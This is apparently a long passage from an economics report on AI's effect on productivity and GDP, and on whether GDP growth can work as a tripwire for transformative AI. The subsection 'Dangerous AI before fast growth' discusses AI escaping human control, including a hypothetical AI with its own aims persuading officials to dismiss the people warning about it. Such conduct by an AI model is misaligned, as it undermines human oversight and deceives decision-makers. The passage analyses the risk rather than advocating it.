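The relative output of products that became expensive fell as buyers moved away from them, which rules out Baumol's fixed-ratio case. The size of the growth penalty depends on how much buyers shifted their purchases.

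Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2017) measured the penalty in *Unbalanced Growth Slowdown* by holding the mix of 30 US industries fixed while letting each industry keep its own productivity growth. The gap between the growth rates in the next table is due entirely to the industry weights.

| Mix of industries | 30 industries | Goods, fast services and slow services |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1947 | 2.44% a year | 2.31% a year |
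| As in 2010 | 1.72% a year | 1.73% a year |

Productivity would have risen about 4.6-fold over 63 years with the 1947 mix and 2.9-fold with the 2010 mix. The 0.72-point difference in annual growth is the gap between these two fixed mixes, but the actual mix moved from the first towards the second. If it moved steadily, the average loss over the period was about half as large, though by 2010 the economy was losing the full 0.72 points a year.

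Baqaee and Burstein's TFP figures imply a smaller difference of about 0.3 points a year between the 1947 and 2014 mixes. Either estimate is large compared with normal growth of about 2%, since a few tenths of a point compound over decades, but far too small to hide growth of 10% or 30%.

In the second column of the table, three broad sectors reproduce most of the result, so the growth of slow services matters rather than the growth of services in general. The slow group includes education, health, real estate, and hotels and restaurants. Productivity fell slightly in health and in hotels and restaurants. Some of this may be mismeasurement, especially in health.

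León-Ledesma and Moro treat the slowdown from the move into services as well understood. They point out that real investment also rises relative to real GDP as economies develop. As Jones's equipment figures illustrate, much of such a rise can reflect cheaper investment goods rather than a larger share of each year's spending.

The size of a slowdown also depends on how one defines total output. *Measuring Aggregate Economic Activity*, by Valentinyi, Duernecker and Herrendorf, compares the Fisher index of GDP with GDP measured in consumption units, the amount of consumption that a year's output could buy. The two grew at considerably different rates in the postwar United States. When machines become cheap relative to consumer goods, a Fisher index counts the extra machines as growth in quantity, while GDP in consumption units counts only the consumer goods they could be exchanged for.

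### Why the past drag may not continue

In *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (2024), Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi fitted a model to postwar US data and found that broad categories of services are substitutes (σ above 1), so the services that become relatively cheap gain expenditure share. In the model, services with slow productivity growth do not take over the economy, and the drag on growth is smaller in the future than it was in the past. They therefore argue against projecting the past US slowdown forward.

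This result matters for AI because it concerns the sector AI is likely to affect first. If AI made some services much cheaper and people readily used them in place of others, their weight in GDP would rise. The result does not directly contradict Jones and Tonetti's low σ, which describes how tasks combine in production. For example, a law firm may need both research and court appearances, while its clients can choose between hiring the firm and buying a different service.

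According to Duernecker's work on structural change since the 1970s, the move into services has strongly reduced productivity growth in most European countries and may continue to do so. Duernecker expects the effect to diminish rapidly in the United States. The outlook differs because services with stagnant productivity have expanded greatly in Europe. Countries with access to the same technologies can therefore lose quite different amounts of growth, depending on what their people buy and which industries employ them.

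### How far the comparison with AI goes

This history is most informative about AI that remains a product or a tool. Computer output grew 60% a year in the late 1990s. A technology growing at that rate would need a weight of about 17% in GDP to add 10 percentage points to GDP growth, while computers had a weight of about 1%.

AI that could do most paid work would differ from lamps and computers, which left most tasks to people. Korinek and McKelvey think AI may overcome that limit. The tasks exposed to AI also account for far more income than lighting or computing ever did, so the small weights of past technologies are a poor guide to AI's eventual weight.

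Past estimates of the drag are also a poor guide to how quickly it could develop. Suppose the elasticity of substitution (σ) between fast and slow sectors is 0.5. If productivity grows 3 percentage points a year faster in the fast sector, spending on its output relative to the slow sector's takes about 46 years to halve. With a gap of 30 points, it takes less than five. Growth would be much higher at first with the larger gap, but this might be visible only briefly unless AI also began to do the work of the slow sectors.

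Jones notes that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and expects AI to have a larger effect between 2015 and 2045 than the internet had between 1990 and 2020. The earlier delays are reasonable evidence that businesses need time to reorganise around a technology, but weaker evidence about AI that can do some of the reorganising itself.

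## What US output and productivity figures show of AI since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, so US statistics now cover almost four years in which people and businesses have used generative AI. Labour productivity has grown faster in those years than in the 2010s, but total factor productivity (TFP) growth has been ordinary. Economists disagree about whether AI has contributed much to either.

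### The figures up to late 2026

Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). BEA's first estimate was 3.4%. Growth was about twice the second quarter's 2.2%, but quarterly rates vary widely. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports that nowcasts, which estimate growth before official data are released, point to 2.9% for the fourth quarter of 2026.

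*Productivity and Costs* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) report with the main productivity figures, shows that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, and 2.4% over the full year to that quarter. Output rose 2.6% over the same year, slightly below its average of 2.7% since late 2019, so one strong quarter does not yet amount to an acceleration.

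| | Recent growth per year | Earlier growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, nonfarm business | 2.3% (late 2019 to Q3 2026) | 1.5% (2007–19), 2.2% (since 1947) |
| Output per hour, all business | 2.5% (2023 to Q2 2026) | 3.3% (1996–2004), 1.5% (2005–22) |
| TFP, all business | 1.1% (year to Q2 2026) | 1.2% (1950–2023) |

The second row comes from the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026). Productivity growth has risen by a full percentage point since 2022, a large increase by normal standards. Even if AI had caused all of it, the effect would be smaller than that of the 1996–2004 computer boom.

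The recent TFP figure is from the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), and the earlier average is the one Jones and Tonetti used. Labour productivity grew about 2.0% in the year to mid-2026. TFP growth accounts for 1.1 points of this, and more capital per hour and changes in the workforce account for the rest. The bank also estimates that businesses used their staff and equipment about 1.5% more intensively. Adjusted for this, TFP fell 0.4%. Quarterly estimates like these are noisy, but annual TFP growth also slowed, from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, according to BLS figures reported in Wichita Liberty's *America’s Economic Engine Is Still Running* (2026).

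In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that most of the pickup in productivity growth began before generative AI spread, and they think AI's effect on aggregate productivity has so far been small. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers another explanation, that companies kept spare workers in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and later ran down the surplus. This should be a one-off gain, so the explanation becomes less convincing the longer fast growth lasts.

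Imas changed his mind in March 2026, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), after a large upward revision to the data, which he read as a sign of gains from AI. That month, BLS (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked in six consecutive quarters and left output unchanged. AI replacing labour could explain the same output from fewer hours, but so could companies shedding workers they didn't need.

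### How AI enters GDP

AI affects GDP first through spending on data centres and later through sales of AI services. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, give costs for a single rack of servers that make the accounting easier to follow. A rack with 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling. The servers themselves cost about $3 million of that. If they come from abroad and US companies supply everything else, the effect on GDP in the year of installation is

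$4.5 million of investment − $3 million of imports = $1.5 million

Statisticians subtract imports because the investment figure includes servers made abroad, which are not part of US output. The subtraction does not mean that imports make the country poorer. The resulting output figure may be slightly too low, because American companies such as Nvidia design the chips and the accounts may not fully record their profits as exports.

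Cloud companies charge at least $6.6 million for a year's use of an equivalent rack. How much of that revenue adds to GDP depends on who pays.

| Buyer of the computing | Where it appears in the accounts | Addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign company | Exports | $6.6 million |
| US AI company training a model | Investment in research | $6.6 million |
| US government department | Government consumption | $6.6 million |
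| US carmaker that sells the same cars as before | Intermediate input | $0 |

An AI company might instead use the rack to answer questions from households with paid subscriptions. The rental is then an intermediate input, but the subscriptions count as consumption. The carmaker's value added falls by as much as the data centre's rises, as with the law firms in the earlier example. If AI lets the carmaker employ fewer people, GDP rises only when the people it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

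Carpinelli and colleagues expect that, within months, income from new data centres will add about as much to GDP as the investment in them did. They assume that a large share of AI services goes straight to final users, because few other businesses use AI heavily yet. That assumption is doubtful because Bontadini and colleagues found that businesses make up almost all the buyers of access to AI models. Exports and research would still count as final output, but nobody has good data on what share of AI services goes to final uses.

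### What AI investment added in 2025

The official category closest to AI investment is IT equipment and software, which excludes data-centre buildings and includes plenty of IT unrelated to AI. In the first quarter of 2025 this investment grew at an annual rate of 36% and made up about 4% of GDP, so by the share-weighted formula it added about 1.4 points to growth. But imports of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 236%. After subtracting technology imports, Carpinelli and colleagues estimate the contribution at just under 0.3 points.

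| Percentage points, at annual rates | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology investment minus technology imports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Consumer spending | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Real GDP growth, as estimated in January 2026 | −0.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

On average, technology investment contributed about 0.4 percentage points of the 2.5% annual GDP growth. Carpinelli and colleagues put its share of growth at around 20%, though their rounded figures give closer to 15%. Both are far below the 92% that the economist Jason Furman calculated as its share of the increase in demand in the first half of the year, before subtracting imports.

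Counting what IT industries produce, rather than what buyers spend on IT investment, gives contributions to growth of 0.5 percentage points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in that half-year. This measure is higher because it also includes services that the industries sell using equipment they already own.

None of these calculations estimates how much the economy would have grown without AI, when some of the money and labour would have gone into other projects. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that data centres are pushing interest rates up, but that lower housing investment has offset the effect for now.

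### Growth from building data centres

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose spending on data centres, net of imports, rises from 1% of GDP to 2% in one year. GDP growth that year is about a percentage point higher, even if AI never makes anyone more productive. If spending stays at 2% the next year, it adds almost nothing to growth, and if it falls back to 1%, growth is about a percentage point lower.

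High GDP growth is also ambiguous, because it may come from spending on building AI rather than from the benefits of using it. For example, BEA attributes the acceleration in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to investment and government spending. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew 5.8%, faster than GDP, and some of that demand went to imports.

Labour productivity rises when workers get more equipment, so an increase is not enough to show gains from AI. Total factor productivity (TFP) is a better test, but a building boom can also raise it by keeping staff and machines busier, so the version adjusted for utilisation is more useful. The San Francisco Fed's latest estimates, from August, end with the second quarter, so they cannot yet show what drove the third-quarter figures.

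A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) proposes indicators for judging whether AI's effects are still mostly limited to investment or have begun to transform the wider economy. According to the note, financial markets have reacted strongly to news about AI, but data on output and jobs show few signs of a broad transformation.

### Four explanations for modest gains

| Explanation | What it predicts |
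|---|---|
| AI is still a small part of the economy | Large gains in industries that make or use a lot of AI, and a growing effect on the total as their share rises |
| Businesses need time and unmeasured investment | Little or no gain for heavy users at first, then a large one |
| AI prices fall as fast as quantities rise | Very fast growth in real AI output, but no increase in its weight in GDP |
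| The gains are small | Heavy users do little better than light users, even after years |

These explanations can both be true, and there is some evidence for the first. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI output was only about 0.8% of US GDP in 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that a few industries account for most of the national pickup in productivity growth. Industries that use AI more have had faster productivity growth, but AI adoption explains little of the overall shift. Both can be true if the heavy users of AI are still a small part of the economy.

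The second explanation has a precedent in IT, where massive investment between the 1970s and 1990s did not at first make the economy more efficient (Fortune, 2026). Mismeasurement can explain part of such a delay. Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and it moves 10 of them to redesigning its work around AI. Measured productivity drops 10%, because the accounts do not count new procedures as investment. A year later the 10 return to their old jobs, and the new procedures let everyone produce 10% more. Output goes from 90 to 110, so measured productivity rises 22%. Counting the redesign as 10 units of output would instead show no change in the first year and a 10% rise in the second.

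Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve. The faster growth of AI-using industries doesn't look like a dip, although the early adopters may have been growing quickly anyway. The J-curve is hard to disprove in its early years because it predicts weak figures now and strong ones later. It would become less plausible if companies that reorganised around AI in 2023 still had no productivity gains by the end of the decade.

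So far, falling prices are a poor explanation for why AI-driven productivity gains might not show up in GDP growth. AI is getting cheaper at a given level of capability, but Korinek and McKelvey estimate that total spending on it more than doubled in 2025, so its share of the economy is rising. Lower prices also haven't spread to the things AI helps to produce. The St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) finds that producer prices have tended to rise more slowly in industries with unusually strong productivity growth than in other industries, but Carollo and colleagues report that prices for memory chips and software have risen enough to raise headline inflation. Falling prices could explain more once supply catches up with demand.

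The Congressional Budget Office assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, mention two ways the effect could stay small: public resistance could slow the spread of AI, or AI's contribution could only offset weaker progress elsewhere. An effect of 0.1 points would be impossible to see in the current figures because revisions can be larger than that. Between November and December 2026, BLS revised productivity growth over the past year from 2.1% to 2.4%.

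### Which data could separate them

National totals are consistent with all four explanations, so they do little to distinguish them. A better test would compare how much each industry's productivity growth has changed since 2022 with how intensively the industry uses AI. If AI is raising productivity growth, the largest improvements should be in the industries that use it most, and the gap between them and other industries should widen as they use it more. Fast-growing industries may adopt AI first, so comparing each industry with its own past would help separate AI's effect from growth that was already fast.

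Yearly releases such as BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* already provide the productivity data for this test, but data on how intensively each industry uses AI is harder to get. Coyle and Poquiz compare two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, in which about a fifth of businesses were using or testing AI. The share was about a third in transport, storage and communication and 11–12% in construction. Such surveys count a company where one person tries a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its whole operation around AI.

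The difference matters because most use is still light. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US executives, found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives thought AI had raised productivity by more than the measured gains. They may be too optimistic, but the measurements may also be too low, because the gains seem to come mainly through innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs, and price indexes often miss product improvements. Comparing industries would therefore work best where output is easy to measure.

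The same comparison could test whether companies were only reducing surplus staff. If they were, productivity should have risen most in the industries that kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021, whether or not they use much AI.

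## GDP growth as a tripwire for transformative AI

US growth since 2023 has stayed far below the rates that AI researchers associate with a transformation. Some of them envision a world economy growing 20% or more a year. Even the lowest of the common thresholds would require total factor productivity (TFP) to grow about three times as fast as it usually has. Most of these thresholds began as definitions or forecasting aids. For a threshold to work as a tripwire, growth must cross it when AI transforms the economy, stay below it otherwise, and cross early enough for governments to respond.

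### Where the thresholds come from

The idea of a tripwire comes from work on AI capabilities. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) discusses commitments in which a company names a dangerous capability as a tripwire, such as the ability to guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon. If a model has that capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. Naming the capability in advance gives companies time to prepare costly safeguards without slowing down models that don't need them. An economic tripwire has the same structure but uses a statistic, such as GDP growth, instead of a capability.

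In 2016 Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra, who tried to forecast its arrival for the same organisation, needed a more exact definition. World growth had risen from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, so Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would cause another tenfold acceleration. From today's 2–3%, that means growth of 20–30% a year. Davidson explains that Open Philanthropy wanted a working date for transformative AI to help it choose between AI and other causes.

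Cotra defines software as transformative AI if growth would accelerate tenfold once people used it everywhere it was profitable. If governments banned such software, it would still qualify, and world growth would stay at 3%. This definition is reasonable for forecasting technology, but it means that we cannot tell from actual GDP growth whether the technology exists.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test for whether powerful AI arrives gradually or suddenly. The arrival is a "slow takeoff" if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%, so even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for periods in history that would have failed a similar test, when world output doubled in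 some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. This seems to have happened only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines such AI as AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average. With the US average of 1.2% that Jones and Tonetti use, the threshold is 3.6–6% a year. If capital earns a third of income and grows as fast as output, output per worker would then grow 5.4–9% a year, well below Cotra's range.

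The threshold also depends on which years the historical average covers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* puts US TFP growth in the decades after the Second World War at about 2%, which would move the threshold to 6–10%. The difference hardly matters for a research agenda, but a law that imposed a new tax once growth crossed the threshold would have to name the data series and the years.

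| Proposal | Threshold | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2024 | A model has a named dangerous capability | Triggering safeguards |
| Cotra | World growth of 20–30% a year, if people use the AI wherever it is profitable | Defining transformative AI in order to forecast its date |
| Christiano | World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Forecasting how gradual the change will be |
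| Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal | TFP growth of three to five times its historical average | Defining a field of research |

*The Economics of Transformative AI*, an earlier draft by the same three economists, mentions output growth of 30% a year as one proposed mark of transformative AI. But it lists more than a dozen other indicators and warns that none will have a sharp boundary.

In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek explain that when they commissioned papers for a September 2025 conference, they asked contributors to assume that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed, and to work out what would follow. This definition leaves the effect on growth open, whereas one based on growth would not count AI as transformative if it could do nearly everything but left GDP growth at 2%.

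### A 10% threshold in a two-sector economy

Suppose a government sets its tripwire at real GDP growth of 10% a year. That looks safe, because no developed economy has sustained growth that fast.

Now suppose AI has automated a sector that takes 30% of spending. Productivity there doubles every year, a continuous rate of 69%, while productivity in the rest of the economy grows 1% a year. Workers can move between the two, and relative prices follow relative productivity. With s for the automated sector's expenditure share, real GDP growth is

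g = s × 69% + (1 − s) × 1%

The ratio of spending on the automated sector to spending on everything else changes at a rate of (σ − 1) × 68% a year, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. The next table gives the growth rate at each date.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 21.5% | 16.9% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 1.9% |
| σ = 1 | 21.5% | 21.5% | 21.5% | 21.5% | 21.5% |
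| σ = 1.5 | 21.5% | 26.7% | 38.2% | 49.0% | 64.5% |

The technology is the same in every row. With σ at 0.5, GDP growth drops below 10% after about three years. Someone who first looked in year five would see healthy but not astonishing growth, even though productivity in the automated sector was still doubling every year. With σ at 1.5, GDP growth would make the productivity gains obvious.

The low figures in the first row are partly accurate. However productive the automated sector becomes, it can raise real GDP to at most (1 ÷ 0.7)^(1/(1−σ)) times its initial level, which is 2.04 times when σ is 0.5. About half of that gain has occurred by the time growth drops below 10%. If workers could not leave the automated sector, the maximum gain would be only 43%, and growth would fall below 10% within about 18 months.

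But the tripwire was probably meant to detect what AI can do, not to measure living standards. By year ten the automated sector is about a thousand times as productive as at the start. GDP growth of 1.9% would fairly measure how fast people were gaining from it but badly understate what the machines could do. So Jones could be right that slow growth would reflect small gains, and GDP growth could still be a poor tripwire.

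One remedy is to look at the level of GDP as well as its growth rate. With σ at 0.5, real GDP rises about 2.2-fold in ten years, compared with 1.2-fold for an economy growing at 2% a year. A tripwire set at 50% above the earlier GDP trend would be triggered just after year three, and GDP would still be above that threshold decades later.

Looking at levels does not help if the automated sector is small. The sector must account for about 13% of spending to lift growth to 10%. If AI automated only software, which is 2% of US GDP, growth would start at 2.4%. Growth would never reach 10% if σ were 1 or below, and would take almost six years to reach it if σ were 1.5.

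Raising the threshold to 30%, Davidson's figure for explosive growth, makes the result depend even more on demand. Growth never reaches 30% when σ is 0.5, but it does in about a year and a half when σ is 1.5.

### Steady progress, sudden growth

Growth can also give little warning in the opposite case, when AI's weight in GDP is rising. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part starts small and grows steadily, it has almost no effect on total output until shortly before it dominates.

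For example, suppose AI produces 0.1% of world output and grows fivefold every year, the rest grows 3% a year, and relative prices do not change. World output then grows by 3.4%, 4.9%, 12%, 44% and 145% in successive years. The first one-year doubling begins in the fourth year, when output is about 50% larger than at the start. By Christiano's test this is not a slow takeoff, even though AI output grows at a constant rate. With these starting figures, the takeoff would count as slow only if AI output grew less than about 3.2-fold a year.

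A 10% threshold works better here because growth passes it in year three, two years before growth reaches 145%. But statisticians can publish the figure for year three only after that year ends, and by then the economy is already in year four, when it grows 44%.

The example holds relative prices fixed. If AI output became cheaper and σ was below 1, growth would accelerate less and might not reach the threshold.

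### Misses, false alarms and delays

A growth tripwire can fail in three ways, and each has several causes that the earlier evidence illustrates.

| Failure | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed transformation | New goods | Growth of 1.5% after full automation in Trammell's two-good economy |
| Missed transformation | Lost weight | Growth of 1.9% in year ten when σ is 0.5 |
| Missed transformation | Unpriced quality | Free chatbots, or better public services that statisticians value at cost |
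| False alarm | Investment boom | Data-centre construction, before AI makes anyone more productive |
| False alarm | Recovery | Growth of 11% in an economy that regains what it lost in a 10% slump |
| False alarm | Change of method | US growth in 1998 of 4.5% at 1995 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices |
| Delay | Publication lag | TFP estimates from August as the latest available in early December 2026 |
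| Delay | Revision | US growth for the third quarter of 2026, first 3.4% and then 4.3% |

A tripwire based on world GDP can also miss rapid growth in a single country. If a country with a quarter of world output grew 30% a year while everyone else grew 3%, world growth would be 9.75%, just under a 10% threshold. A national tripwire would catch this if that country had one.

An investment boom is unlikely to cause a false alarm at a 10% threshold. Data-centre spending, net of imports, would have to rise by about 8% of GDP in a single year to lift US growth from 2% to 10%. Reaching a 5% threshold would take a rise of only 3% of GDP, which is still large but more plausible. The lower thresholds that follow from the TFP definition are therefore more prone to false alarms, at least when applied to output rather than TFP.

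Recoveries cause false alarms mainly when a rule uses growth in a single quarter. If output falls 2.5% in one quarter and fully recovers in the next, the recovery shows up as growth at an annual rate of 10.7%. A longer window avoids this but delays the response. Suppose growth jumps from 2% to 15% a year on 1 January. Growth over the latest four quarters first passes 10% in the third-quarter figures, which are first estimated in late October. A single-quarter rule could have triggered in April, while a rule requiring two full years of fast growth would take about two years to trigger.

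A false alarm caused by a change of method is easier to prevent. The rule could specify a chained index and ignore any rise in growth that disappears when statisticians apply the old method to the new data. But a rule tied to the old method would also ignore real growth revealed by a better price index. Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound for the AI-related growth missing from the official US figures was 4 percentage points in 2025.

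Missed transformations are the hardest failure to fix. Better data would help with quality that prices don't capture, but not with the other two causes, which come from what people want to buy.

### Dangerous AI before fast growth

The tripwire discussed so far is meant to detect an economic transformation. Many people who use growth thresholds worry more about AI escaping human control, and for them GDP growth could rise too late to serve as a warning, even if GDP measured the economy perfectly.

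Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both that point and any acceleration in GDP growth, but the two might depend on different capabilities and follow them after different delays. Anyone who treats growth as a sign of danger therefore has to show that the capabilities are closely related and the delays are similar.

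Several of Kokotajlo's scenarios depend on what AI costs. To speed up the whole economy, AI must be cheaper than people at many jobs, and businesses must design products, build factories and displace established competitors. A single system that cost $1 million a day to run would be useless for that, but a political faction that wanted a brilliant strategist might be able to afford it. An AI with its own aims might only have to persuade officials that the people warning about it were too cautious, without gaining political power itself. That would probably take less time than rebuilding the world's supply chains. In another scenario, rival powers keep their best AI for themselves, so it adds little to output.

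Kokotajlo also draws a parallel with European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world growth was still close to its old trend and did not pick up strongly until around 1850. For many of the people whom Europeans conquered, the decisive events came long before output accelerated. Open Philanthropy similarly notes that the Industrial Revolution's eventual effects may have been practically guaranteed by 1810, before most of them had happened.

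Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this parallel, though it is suggestive. The conquests began long before the Industrial Revolution and used different technology, so they were not early effects of the inventions that later raised growth. With AI, the same systems might be useful for both business and conquest.

A good objection to the general argument is that AI can be economically useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some acceleration in growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require AI to automate perhaps 30% of the tasks people do, and that by then it might also have automated enough to cause a catastrophe. The 30% is a guess, and the reply shows only that an early catastrophe is possible. Christiano was not convinced either. Kokotajlo later recounted that Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than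 earlier products, so businesses could use them and raise growth before much better versions existed.

Kokotajlo does not claim that the danger must come before growth accelerates, and accepts that it could come at the same time or years later. Still, ordinary GDP growth cannot reassure anyone that dangerous AI is far away, because a capability could cause a disaster before it affects GDP.

Karnofsky's capability tripwires have an advantage over GDP growth. A company can test a model before releasing it, and a model that fails an easy test of, say, biological knowledge is unlikely to pass a much harder one. GDP responds only after businesses have bought the model and changed how they work.

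The best defence of GDP is that AI companies have far less influence over it than over tests of their own models. A company can choose which of those tests to run and how to describe the results. In the United States, BEA produces the GDP figures, and it publishes its methods, revises its estimates in public and takes its data from many businesses and agencies. A model that performed badly in a capability test, for whatever reason, would still raise output if it did valuable work for customers. GDP also covers uses of AI that nobody thought to test for, as long as someone pays for the result.

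Kokotajlo acknowledges that world GDP is concrete and easy to measure, but would rather have an imprecise measure of the right thing. He considers the market value of leading AI companies a significantly better proxy. But precision matters more for a policy trigger than for a forecast, because legislators and courts have to agree on whether the condition has been met. A sustained rise in growth to 10% would also be very strong evidence that something extraordinary had happened, even if that evidence came late. GDP growth is therefore a better trigger for policies that can wait, such as sharing the gains from automation, than for those meant to prevent a catastrophe.

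### What economists expect GDP to do

If GDP growth is a good indicator of AI's power, forecasters should predict much higher growth when they assume very powerful AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the working paper on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, tested this.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction) and 401 members of the public. The survey described three levels of capability that AI might reach by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching them on cost and reliability. Respondents forecast US growth both with and without assuming this scenario. The table shows the median forecasts.

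| | All things considered, 2025–29 | Rapid AI progress, 2025–29 | All things considered, 2045–49 | Rapid AI progress, 2045–49 (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

Even if AI outperforms people at most tasks, the typical 80% range for GDP growth stays below 10% in every group of forecasters. If these forecasters are right, a 10% tripwire would probably never go off, even with AI that capable. Some individual AI experts forecast growth above 10%, but the medians don't reflect those forecasts.

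A lower threshold does not solve the problem, because the forecasts with and without rapid progress overlap so much. Suppose an economist gives the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the average among economists in the survey, and agrees with the median economist that growth in 2025–29 has a 10% chance of exceeding 5.5% a year in that scenario. Suppose also that the economist puts this chance at 2% in each of the other two scenarios. Growth above 5.5% would then be strong evidence of very capable AI, raising the economist's probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 45%. Growth below 5.5% would be almost no evidence against it, lowering that probability only to 13%.

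Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about long-run outcomes mostly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. On average, economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance but still expected ordinary growth. A modest growth forecast therefore doesn't imply that the forecaster expects slow AI progress.

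The survey records the respondents' beliefs, which could be wrong. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it, and the researchers then excluded those who did not meet the criteria. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and region. The forecasts also conflict with growth models in which machines replace workers completely. The rapid scenario falls somewhat short of complete replacement, but the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% two decades after AI surpasses people at most tasks. Someone who holds that view needs strong reasons to expect lasting bottlenecks.

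The economists' written reasons included slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Some also raised the possibility of war, social collapse or human extinction, all of which would reduce growth. Others thought large numbers of people might stop working. At the optimistic end, some doubted that US GDP would remain a relevant measure, since economic activity might move into space or the United States might no longer exist.

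The same growth forecast can thus come from someone who expects AI to change little and from someone who expects enormous gains but also a serious chance of disaster. Trammell, who co-wrote the survey, has said that people often use growth forecasts as proxies for AI's effect on geopolitics or its risk to humanity. He sees some connection, but a much weaker one than he used to. A growth forecast is useful to a finance ministry projecting tax revenue, but researchers need to ask separately about the chance of a catastrophe, because a forecast of 3.5% growth may already take that chance into account.

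## Tripwires based on other economic measures

GDP growth is only one of the statistics that should change if AI transforms the economy. Income would probably shift from workers to the owners of machines, companies would hold more computers and software, and energy use and interest rates might rise. Statisticians can measure some of these changes without a price index, but diverging prices can still affect them.

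### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that the United States was heading for a singularity, a point after which advances in information technology and AI make growth rise rapidly. He dated the singularity to the year in which growth would pass 20%. In his model, capital readily replaces labour (σ above 1) and information technology makes capital more and more productive. Growth passes 20% at about the time that capital's share of income passes 80%. Workers' share then shrinks towards zero, but their wages rise faster and faster because total output grows so quickly.

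| Test | US evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1, and too uncertain to place above or below it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | 1.0% a year in 2000–14, far below its peak in the 1950s | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80% is about a century away |
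| Capital is growing ever faster than output | Capital has fallen slowly relative to output since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, mostly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Statistics are missing rapid productivity growth | No broad acceleration outside information technology | Negative |

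The sixth test is whether the missing productivity growth appears in the industries that buy computers. If computers had improved more than the statistics recorded, those industries would have seemed to produce more and more from the same inputs, so their TFP growth would have accelerated.

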